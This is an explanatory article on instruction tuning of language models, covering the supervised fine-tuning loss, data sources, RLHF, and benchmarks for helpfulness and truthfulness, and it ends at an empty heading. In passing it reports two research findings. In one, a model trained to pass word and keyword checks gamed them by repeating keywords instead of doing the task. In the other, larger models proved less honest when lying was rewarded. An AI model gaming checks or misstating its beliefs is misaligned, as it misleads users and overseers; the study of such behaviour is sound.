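# Instruction tuning on user prompts and human demonstrations: effects on helpfulness and truthfulness

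## How a text predictor is trained to answer requests

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. It follows pretraining, in which a model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it can only continue a piece of text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable responses, until it responds to new requests in the same way. Researchers worked out the method in its present form around 2021 and 2022, and developers still use it to start turning a base model into an assistant. There is little doubt that it makes models more useful. Its effect on truthfulness is less settled, because a model that learns to answer as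 a knowledgeable person would may give the right answer or may guess in a knowledgeable tone.

### One prompt, two models

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the example prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see.

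GPT-3 was predicting text, as it had been trained to do. On the web, a line like that prompt may well appear in a list of similar lines, and the most likely continuation of a list is its next item. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave this explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying the model was guessing the pattern of "text on a random webpage". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 also did this in French. When asked for a story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story requests.

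People who used base models learned to work around this by writing prompts whose natural continuation was the answer. One typical GPT-3 prompt gives a passage, mentions a second grader who asked what it meant, and stops where the plain-language version should begin. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put fourteen fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, before every user's message, which was enough to make a base model behave much like an assistant.

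So a base model can often do a task but does not reliably do it when asked. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 95.4% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems in at least one of twenty attempts, against 91.5% for the tuned version. Tuning did help a smaller model, raising a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 29.0% to 67.2% on a harder set. OpenAI said its own training "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, and the small amount of computing it required is consistent with that. Training the largest GPT-3 on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, according to Ouyang and colleagues, against 3,640 for pretraining.

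Base and instruction-tuned models were easier to tell apart in 2022 than they are now. Many developers add a training phase between pretraining and posttraining, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the data for this phase often include text already formatted as instructions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. A recent base model may therefore answer the moon-landing prompt before any instruction tuning, and comparing such a model before and after tuning could understate the effect of instruction data.

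### The training, step by step

The procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses. A demonstration is a response that a person wrote to show the model how to answer. Labelers are the people paid to write demonstrations or judge outputs. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs that cover many kinds of instruction, so that the model also follows instructions that were not in its training data.

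Training software joins each prompt to its response in one sequence, with markers separating the user's part from the assistant's. The model then assigns a probability to each token of the response, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise those probabilities, then repeats the process with the next batch of pairs. The objective is still next-token prediction, as *Position* (2025) points out, but the training text has changed. The model also learns the conventions of a conversation from this text. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the stage that introduces the separate roles of system, user and assistant, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses it to teach a fluent base model how to finish an answer, call tools and keep to the language requested.

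The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the response token at position t, y_<t are the response tokens before it, and the sum runs over the response. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the total loss is about 2.30 and the mean per token about 0.77. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, which is the model's chance of producing exactly this response. The total loss is the negative natural logarithm of that chance, so lowering the loss in training raises the chance.

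The usual instruction-tuning loss is the average over all response tokens in the dataset (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*). Long responses therefore count for more than short ones, and the effect can be large. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon trained an assistant from a public base model, reports that mathematics and coding-agent examples made up 18.8% of the training pairs but 49.1% of the tokens used to compute the loss.

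Prompt tokens are usually left out of the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reason: the model should learn to produce the assistant's reply, and training it to predict users' questions wastes training signal and may lead it to memorize them. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) instead proposes computing the loss on both prompt and response. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on the two parts, and the standard weighting did not give the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they picked the best of 35 weightings after seeing the scores. None of their five benchmarks was designed to test whether a model makes things up.

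### What the loss leaves out

The formula contains a prompt, a response and a probability, but no term for whether the response is true or would help the person who asked. If a labeler writes a wrong date, training makes that date more likely, just as it would the right one. If the model would have given a true answer in different words, the loss still penalizes its wording. The loss also gives the token that carries the date the same weight as a comma.

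Truth and usefulness influence training only through the person who wrote the response. That influence may be large when the writers are careful. But the loss does not measure whether the model has the knowledge the writer used, so imitation can teach a model to guess.

The gap between loss and quality complicates the decision of when to stop training. Developers usually train for several epochs (passes through the data), save copies of the model (checkpoints) as they go, and choose one. Chang and colleagues ran three epochs over 9.01 million examples. The loss per token fell from 0.84 at the start to 0.42 by the end of the first epoch and 0.34 by the end of the third. Scores on held-out tests had flattened within the first epoch, so the team kept a checkpoint from step 3,799 of about 7,100. Ouyang and colleagues had far less data, roughly 13,000 training prompts, and saw the opposite mismatch.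 The loss on unseen pairs got worse after one epoch, but human judges still preferred the later checkpoints, and the team trained for 16 epochs. Developers have not settled on a standard number of epochs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts the best point at about 1.5, while *EngGPT2* ran five.

### Where prompts and responses come from

The easiest prompts to obtain come from existing datasets. Academic researchers in language processing have built hundreds of these for tasks such as translation or sentiment classification, each with inputs and correct outputs, and a template is enough to turn an entry into an instruction. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this with 62 datasets and wrote ten templates for each. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting 137-billion-parameter model FLAN. They grouped the datasets by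 type of task and tested FLAN on groups held out of training. Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

Two side experiments matter as much as the main result. In one, models trained on the same data without the instructions did much worse on new tasks, so practice on many tasks does not fully explain the gain. In the other, instruction tuning hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

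T0 followed within weeks. Sanh, Webson and colleagues collected prompt templates from 36 contributors through an open call (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, 2021). They asked for variety because they wanted the model to handle different wordings. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

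Academic datasets exist because their tasks have answers that are easy to score, but users mostly want other things. When Ouyang and colleagues had labelers sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models, about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. Such prompts were hard to collect at first because people seldom sent plain instructions to a model that could not follow them. OpenAI's labelers therefore wrote the first batch themselves. The company trained an early model on that batch, released the model, and collected what users typed into its test page, where the company notified them that it might use their prompts for training.

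Most prompts in InstructGPT's demonstration data still came from labelers, who wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts. Customers wrote the other 1,430. The count overstates the variety of these prompts, because the team built several training examples from a single instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. Customers' prompts outnumber labelers' only in the data for the later training stages.

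The responses also come from different sources. FLAN and T0 use the datasets' existing answers, fitted into a template. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote the responses. They were told to infer the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the prompt, including unstated wishes such as a true answer, and to skip prompts too unclear to interpret. But while producing training data, they were also told to put helpfulness above truthfulness.

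Models now write many of the responses, and a model trained on these imitates people indirectly at best. Alpaca, a widely used dataset, has 52,000 pairs generated by an OpenAI model. Chang and colleagues took their 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Several of those datasets contain the outputs of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

The clearest early evidence of what demonstrations do alone comes from a much smaller dataset. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects and ten on topics that GPT-3 handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer wrote the answers, which had to fit positions the researchers had set in advance. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 80 pairs, and fine-tuned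 a control group on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Raters who did not know which model had produced which text judged the models trained on the 80 pairs closer to the intended positions, especially at the largest size. On an automatic measure of toxic language, the control models scored between the original models and those trained on the 80 pairs, so exposure to good prose explains part of the effect. The researchers used no reinforcement learning, so the rest of the effect comes from the demonstrations. The study examined values and tone but did not test truthfulness.

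### The stage that usually follows

Most assistants then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the model writes between four and nine responses to a prompt, and labelers rank them. A separate reward model learns to predict those rankings and gives each response a single score. An algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for departing too far from its behavior after SFT. Unlike demonstrations, the rankings cover text the model itself produced and include examples of what not to write. Askell and colleagues found that learning from rankings clearly beat imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, but made little difference where an answer simply passes or fails. Some developers skip the reward model. *Instella* (2025) describes SFT on 2.3 million pairs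 followed by direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on preferred and rejected responses.

A study that compares a base model with the same model after both SFT and reinforcement learning measures the combined effect of the two stages. In the best-known case, InstructGPT, labelers much preferred the model's outputs to GPT-3's, but that preference cannot be credited to demonstrations alone because human rankings had also shaped the model. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a version with SFT only, but they chose its checkpoint by the reward model's score, so human rankings influenced that version too. Their reinforcement learning started from a different SFT run, which lasted two epochs and included some pretraining text, so the two versions are not strictly the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Where developers publish scores for each stage, the results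 show gains from both. The Amazon team's model scored 88.3 on a test of following explicit instructions after SFT alone, already above the 83.0 of the base model's official assistant version, and 95.4 after seven further stages of reinforcement learning.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

The most influential description of what developers were training toward comes from Askell and colleagues, who call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, answers concisely, asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest assistant gives accurate information with suitable uncertainty, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and it is honest about its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory output, politely refuses to assist in dangerous acts and takes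 care with sensitive advice. These goals can conflict, most plainly when a user asks for help with something harmful. Askell and colleagues also warn that imitating the answers of "a seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough to make a model honest, which bears directly on training with human demonstrations.

Accuracy and honesty share one heading there, but later work separates them. Truthfulness means that a model's statements are true, and honesty means that they match what the model believes, so a model that has a fact wrong can state a falsehood honestly. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness because they saw no way to determine what GPT-3 believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer a model gives consistently under neutral questioning as its belief, then puts the model in a situation that rewards saying something else. Across 27 models,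 those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest.

Informativeness, the amount of relevant content in a response, is separate from truthfulness. The rating instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) illustrate this with a question about the consequences of breaking a mirror. A reply that it brings seven years of misfortune gives the user information, but the information is false. A reply that only expresses uncertainty asserts nothing false but tells the user nothing. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the benchmark the example comes from, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a falsehood, even when the model could have given the right answer. A model that answered every question with "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the benchmark also scores informativeness.

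## How helpfulness and truthfulness are measured

Researchers measure helpfulness and truthfulness separately because the training loss does not show whether a model has improved on either. They measure helpfulness mostly by asking people or other models to judge responses, and truthfulness by comparing the claims in a response with a reference answer or a body of evidence. Both scores can mislead, because longer answers can score higher on helpfulness without being better, and a model can often raise its truthfulness score by making fewer claims.

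### Comparisons, ratings and yes/no labels

The most common measure of helpfulness is the pairwise comparison, in which a judge reads a prompt and responses from two models, then picks the better response. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Ouyang and colleagues compared each of their models with one fixed baseline, the largest SFT model, because its performance was near the middle of their range. A very weak baseline would lose almost every comparison, so win rates against it would not distinguish the better models. A win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline, the prompts and the judges. It also doesn't measure how much better the winning response was, so a win for slightly nicer phrasing counts as much as a win over nonsense.

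Ouyang and colleagues recovered some of that information by also having labelers score each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality, so two bad responses could both score badly. Labelers then answered yes/no questions about the response, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, met an explicit constraint, or made something up. These answers help explain a low rating, but only when the labeler can see the fault. The team tried a "potentially harmful" label but dropped it because labelers had to speculate about how someone would use the output. Judgments also depend on the instructions given to labelers, who put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

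Labelers who rate helpfulness did not write the prompts, so they have to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intention may differ from what a labeler infers from the prompt alone. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a contract may be deciding whether to sign it, and may care about only one clause. A labeler who doesn't know this may approve a summary because it is fluent. Adding labelers does not solve the problem, since they all read the same text, and close agreement among them may only mean that they guess alike. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people vote between two models' answers to their own prompts, so nobody has to guess their intent. But people who ask a factual question often do not know the answer, and so may be unable to judge which response is correct.

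### What human raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well an overall score reflects factual errors. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the request had much smaller effects.

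The error marks were also flawed. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a statement false. Raters who dislike a response seem to then find other faults in it.

A second experiment varied the tone. The researchers gave models a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or else in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked responses for errors, and the researchers checked a smaller sample carefully themselves. Leaving out responses that declined to answer, the two groups found factual errors at these rates:

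| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they rest on about 60 responses per tone, and the people who checked the responses had designed the study. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, neither problem easily explains a gap between 2% and 25%.

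Raters were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking two responses, and the study's median pay was just over £13 an hour. That works out to less than three minutes for both responses, so many raters probably did not look much up.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused which. But if an assertive tone is partly responsible for higher scores, demonstrations that teach a model to sound knowledgeable could raise its human ratings even if they also lead it to make more errors.

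### Constraints that a program can check

A program can check whether a response follows certain instructions, with little room for opinion. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts, each with one to three such constraints drawn from 25 types. For example, one prompt asks for a blog post on sleeping well in at least 400 words, and a short program counts the words. The strict score uses the response as written. The loose score is calculated after removing things like an introductory line or bold type, because these can make a program reject a response that a person would accept.

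Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, report IFEval scores above 80% for models with as few as 2 billion parameters, and argue that most models have overfitted to its 25 constraint types. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it. Overfitting probably explains part of that drop, but the team also chose constraints for their difficulty, so the comparison does not show how much.

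Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, kept IFEval's constraint types and varied the prompts. They wrote ten close variants of each prompt by rephrasing it, changing a number or adding a harmless extra request, and gave credit only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to about 78%. Some fall is inevitable when a single failure loses all credit, so the drop alone does not show that the model is fragile. A model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random would pass all ten variants only 66% of the time. GPT-5 scored higher than that because its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts.

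The checking programs are fairly accurate. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which combines up to 20 instructions in one prompt, audited 19 of its programs against human labels. Eighteen agreed fully with the labels, after a fix to a bug that caused a line of code formatting to be counted as a title. The other program, which checked for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of fifteen responses.

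A more serious weakness is that 400 words of nonsense will pass a word-count check. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward an 8-billion-parameter model for passing such checks, and its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. But when GPT-4.1 judged only how well the responses did the underlying task, it scored them lower than the model's responses before this training. In one extreme case, a prompt asked what price would maximize a flower shop's profit and also required certain keywords, and the model just repeated the keywords over and over.

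Newer tests also score whether a response completes the task. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) sets 784 tasks that each ask for a document on a given topic. Most supply an outline and attach constraints to particular sections, such as writing one section in German. Programs check the wording and format, while a judge model checks whether the document covers the required content. Strong models do well when constraints apply to single sections, but none scores above 0.85 when every constraint applies to the whole document. The judge model's verdicts on content matched human annotations only moderately (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

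Tests of coding agents also combine programs with model judges. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), scripts check objective constraints over several turns of a project, and a judge agent examines the code to check the rest. *VerIF* (2025) supports this division, finding that code was better at checking length, format and keywords, while a model judge was better at checking style and content. *Harness-IF* (2026) labels each of its 642 constraints by whether it goes with or against the model's default behavior. These labels are useful because doing what it would have done anyway is weak evidence that a model follows instructions.

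### Models as judges

Researchers often use a strong language model to judge answers to open-ended requests, because programs cannot judge most of these answers and human comparisons are slow and expensive. MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark, helped establish the format, in which the judge reads a question and two answers and picks one or declares a tie. A judge model may favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) randomized the order of the answers to address this position bias.

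AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compute a model's win rate against a baseline. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that AlpacaEval's developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations, but that a model could raise its win rate just by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. It then estimates what the model's win rate would have been if the lengths had been equal.

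Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, and its answers are always longer than its opponent's by the same amount. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the regression estimates that the extra length adds 0.60 to the log-odds, subtracting this leaves −0.19, which is a win rate of about 45% for answers of equal length.

The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO*. Length still has some effect on the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. The regression also has no term for tone or formatting, so any preference the judge has for a confident tone or tidy lists still affects the score.

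Agreement with human votes is also limited as evidence, because it shows only that a judge model picks the answers people prefer. If people overlook errors in assertive answers, a judge model could match their votes closely while missing the same errors.

### Checking what a model asserts

A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up. A closed-domain hallucination adds something that is not in a text the model was given, such as a detail in a summary that does not appear in the article. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world. Closed-domain hallucinations are easier to check because the given text contains all the evidence the judge needs. Tests for open-domain hallucinations need an outside standard of truth, and they differ mainly in where that standard comes from.

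*TruthfulQA* consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its standard is strict enough that a claim true only within a belief system, such as one about the personalities of Libras, counts as false. Declining to answer counts as truthful, so studies report both the share of answers that are true and the share that are true and informative. A model that becomes more evasive can raise the first figure while lowering the second. The questions are also a poor sample of what people ask. Some were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage against any other model.

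A long answer can be partly true, so FActScore splits it into small claims and calculates the percentage that evidence supports. The answers are biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, and those pages are the evidence. WildHallucinations applies the method to a wider range of subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, and takes its evidence from web searches.

Wu and colleagues give an example answer that makes four claims about Paris: it is the capital of France, it has the Eiffel Tower, it has the Palace of Versailles, and it has over 3 million people. The last two are false, because the palace is outside Paris and the city itself has just over 2 million residents, so the answer scores 50%. An answer that said only "Paris is the capital of France" would score 100%.

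Wu and colleagues therefore report a separate score for informativeness. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore truthfulness, compares each answer with a baseline model's, and a tie counts as half a win. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead checks answers to questions about images against a list of essential facts. An answer passes only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing. This penalizes omissions as well as errors, but people have to write a list for every question.

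In these long-answer tests, language models usually split the answers into claims and check them, which adds errors. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stick to What You Know* that FActScore's splitting method often produced unverifiable claims from ordinary instruction data, such as claims with a pronoun that referred to nothing.

Short-answer tests avoid most of these difficulties by asking for a single fact. They measure parametric knowledge, the facts a model can recall without looking anything up. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) set the format by grading each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) uses a version of the grading prompt that counts an answer as incorrect if it is incomplete or adds a false claim, and as not attempted if it is too vague to assert anything. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) criticized the original for drawing its questions from a narrow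 set of sources, and replaced it with 1,000 cleaned-up questions.

Cheng and colleagues built a harder successor with 2,104 questions that reflect what users look up and can be answered from Wikipedia. They kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model gets 40% of ordinary questions wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and graded the responses, which could favor Google's models. However, human annotators verified the answers, and a panel that included judges from other companies produced the same ranking.

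AA-Omniscience has 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law, health and software. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a question about the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The prompt states that admitting to not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer. Many tests don't include such an instruction, and a model that guesses on them may not guess when given one.

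### How abstentions change a ranking

An abstention is a response that gives no answer because the model lacks the information. A refusal gives no answer because the request is harmful, though many papers use "refusal" for both. The scoring of abstentions can matter more than the choice of questions.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 62 right and 38 wrong. Model B answers 70, gets 58 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

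| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers out of all questions | 62% | 58% |
| Precision: correct answers out of questions attempted | 62% | 83% |
| F1: harmonic mean of accuracy and precision | 62% | 68% |
| Abstentions count as correct | 62 + 0 = 62 | 58 + 30 = 88 |
| One point per correct answer, minus one per error | 24 | 46 |

Model A leads only on accuracy. When abstentions count as correct, A still scores 62 because it never abstains, and it finishes 26 points behind B. A has 4 more correct answers than B but also 26 more errors, so B leads when the penalty per error exceeds 4/26 of a point, or about 0.15.

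Each rule has a weakness. Accuracy treats an abstention and an error alike, so guessing never lowers the score. Precision rewards a model that answers one easy question and abstains on the rest. F1 is a compromise that makes abstention "neither free nor fatal" (*Thomson*, 2026), but it still rewards fairly poor guesses. F1 equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted, which for B is 116/170. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator, so it raises B's expected score if the answer has more than a 58/170 (34%) chance of being correct.

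Real models also rank differently depending on the metric. On Cheng and colleagues' recall test, OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%). But o3 abstained on only 1.9% of questions, while GPT-5 abstained on 13.3%, so GPT-5 had higher precision (64.3% to 58.2%) and a higher F1 score (59.7 to 57.6).

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) score models by subtracting errors from correct answers and giving abstentions zero. They point out that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, because only three scored above zero. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

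Hallucination rates are especially hard to compare because studies divide errors by different totals. Jackson and colleagues divide by all the questions a model did not get fully right, so Model A's rate is 100%, since it never abstains, and Model B's is 12/42, or 29%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides by all questions, which would give 38% and 12%. In its results, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B showed equal knowledge, each describing 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. But Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

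Declining to answer can also raise a model's score on long answers. Becker and colleagues' version of FActScore treats a declined request as fully supported. A tuned model from the Qwen 3 family declined to write 243 of 500 biographies and scored 79.3, although the evidence supported only 60.5% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. A higher score after instruction tuning could therefore mean that the model makes fewer false claims when it answers, or only that it answers less often. Telling these apart requires separate counts of correct claims, errors and abstentions.

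## Human comparisons on submitted prompts: the InstructGPT study

The InstructGPT study is the best-known evidence that human-written training data make a language model more useful. Ouyang and colleagues trained some models with SFT alone, which shows the effect of demonstrations. Demonstrations made those models more helpful and much less likely to embellish a text they were given, but did little to raise the share of factual questions that the largest model answered both truthfully and informatively.

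### Models, labelers and prompts

The team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations, rank outputs and judge the finished models. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive passages, ranked outputs and wrote responses to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people whose flags and rankings matched their own at least about 75% of the time. They also asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge, but they did not test candidates' factual knowledge.

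To check that the models had not simply adapted to particular people, the team tested them on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. A second group of labelers also repeated the comparisons. These labelers came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test or produced any training data.

The balance between labelers' and customers' prompts shifted from one stage to the next:

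| Training data | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote three kinds of prompt: any task they could think of, an instruction with several worked examples, and tasks based on what people said they wanted when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. The worked examples made many of these prompts long. Prompts in the demonstration data averaged 408 tokens, compared with 115 in the test set. The demonstrations therefore trained the model on somewhat different prompts from those in the test, while reinforcement learning used only customers' prompts. When the model with reinforcement learning beats the model without it, some of the difference may come from the prompts rather than the method.

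### Short demonstrations and sixteen epochs

The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for responses to labelers' own prompts and 39 for responses to customers' prompts. One labeler, asked to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list, wrote nine ingredients separated by commas.

The demonstrations also contained mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues reproduce five demonstrations, chosen to show a range of tasks, and two have factual errors. One labeler, working from a news article, wrote that unemployment claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000, but the article gave the first figure as 866,000. Another wrote that anxiety causes a tight chest because the vagus nerve makes the organs pump blood faster, but that nerve slows the heart. Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but one error is closed-domain and the other is open-domain, and SFT raises the probability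 of both.

Human judges preferred the SFT models from late in the 16 epochs of training, even though the loss on unseen demonstrations had risen after the first epoch. This is probably because the loss depends on the labeler's exact words. After many passes over the same data, a model concentrates its probability on fewer wordings, so the loss rises steeply when a labeler chose a different one. Judges see only the response the model produces, which may still be good.

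One of the study's bias tests suggests that the SFT models became more certain. The test presents pairs of sentences that differ in one pronoun, such as a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" had completed a repair, and measures how evenly the model divides its probability between them. A score of 1 bit means an even split. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and the SFT model 0.503, roughly a change from a 79–21 split to an 89–11 split. By this measure, training on demonstrations made the model more biased. InstructGPT, whose training included only two epochs of demonstrations and a good deal of pretraining text, scored 0.737. A model that is more certain about pronouns may not be more certain about facts, but the result is a reason to check calibration after heavy training on demonstrations.

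### What labelers preferred

Labelers most preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix of examples, and plain GPT-3. Two members of the team competed to find the prefix, each spending an hour with GPT-3 looking for text that would make it follow instructions. The team used the prefix whose outputs scored highest on the reward model.

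At the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. Adding a prefix that took an hour to write to GPT-3's prompts reduced this to 71%. Someone who knew how to write the prefix could therefore get a good part of the gain over plain GPT-3 without training the model. But training had a larger effect than model size, since labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times as large.

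Reinforcement learning accounts for a substantial part of these results. InstructGPT beat the largest SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons, subject to the reservation about prompts given above. Demonstrations account for most of the improvement on a narrower measure, whether an output is appropriate for a customer assistant. OpenAI reports that labelers found 81.1% of GPT-3's outputs appropriate, against 88.0% for SFT and 90.2% for InstructGPT. This suggests that demonstrations quickly teach a model the manner of an assistant, and that rankings then help it give better answers in that manner.

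The preference for InstructGPT held up under several checks. The test prompts had been written for an early InstructGPT model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team also used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results changed little. The second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the omitted group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. The drop was small, so the reward models had learned preferences that the labelers shared.

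### Written demonstrations against academic datasets

The team also fine-tuned two versions of the largest GPT-3, one on the FLAN dataset and one on the T0 dataset, both collections of academic tasks written as instructions. Labelers compared each version with the SFT model. The FLAN version won 29.8% of its comparisons and the T0 version won 26.8%. On the 1-to-7 quality scale, both scored about the same as GPT-3 with the prefix.

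The losing models had seen much more data. The checkpoints used for comparison had each trained on 896,000 examples, while the model trained on demonstrations saw about 200,000, from sixteen passes over 12,725 distinct prompts. More training would probably not have helped, because the FLAN version's reward score had leveled off after about 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the choice of tasks, since customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. They add that academic datasets rarely have the variety of inputs that real users supply.

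This comparison may be the study's best evidence about demonstrations, because none of the three models went through reinforcement learning and the team used the reward model to choose a checkpoint for each. It was not neutral, however, since the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the judges included people who had written the winning model's training data. The ranking might well be different on a test of translation or sentiment classification. The comparison supports the conclusion that a modest number of varied, hand-written responses can improve a model's responses to everyday requests more than a much larger collection of academic tasks can.

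### Made-up details in summaries and extracts

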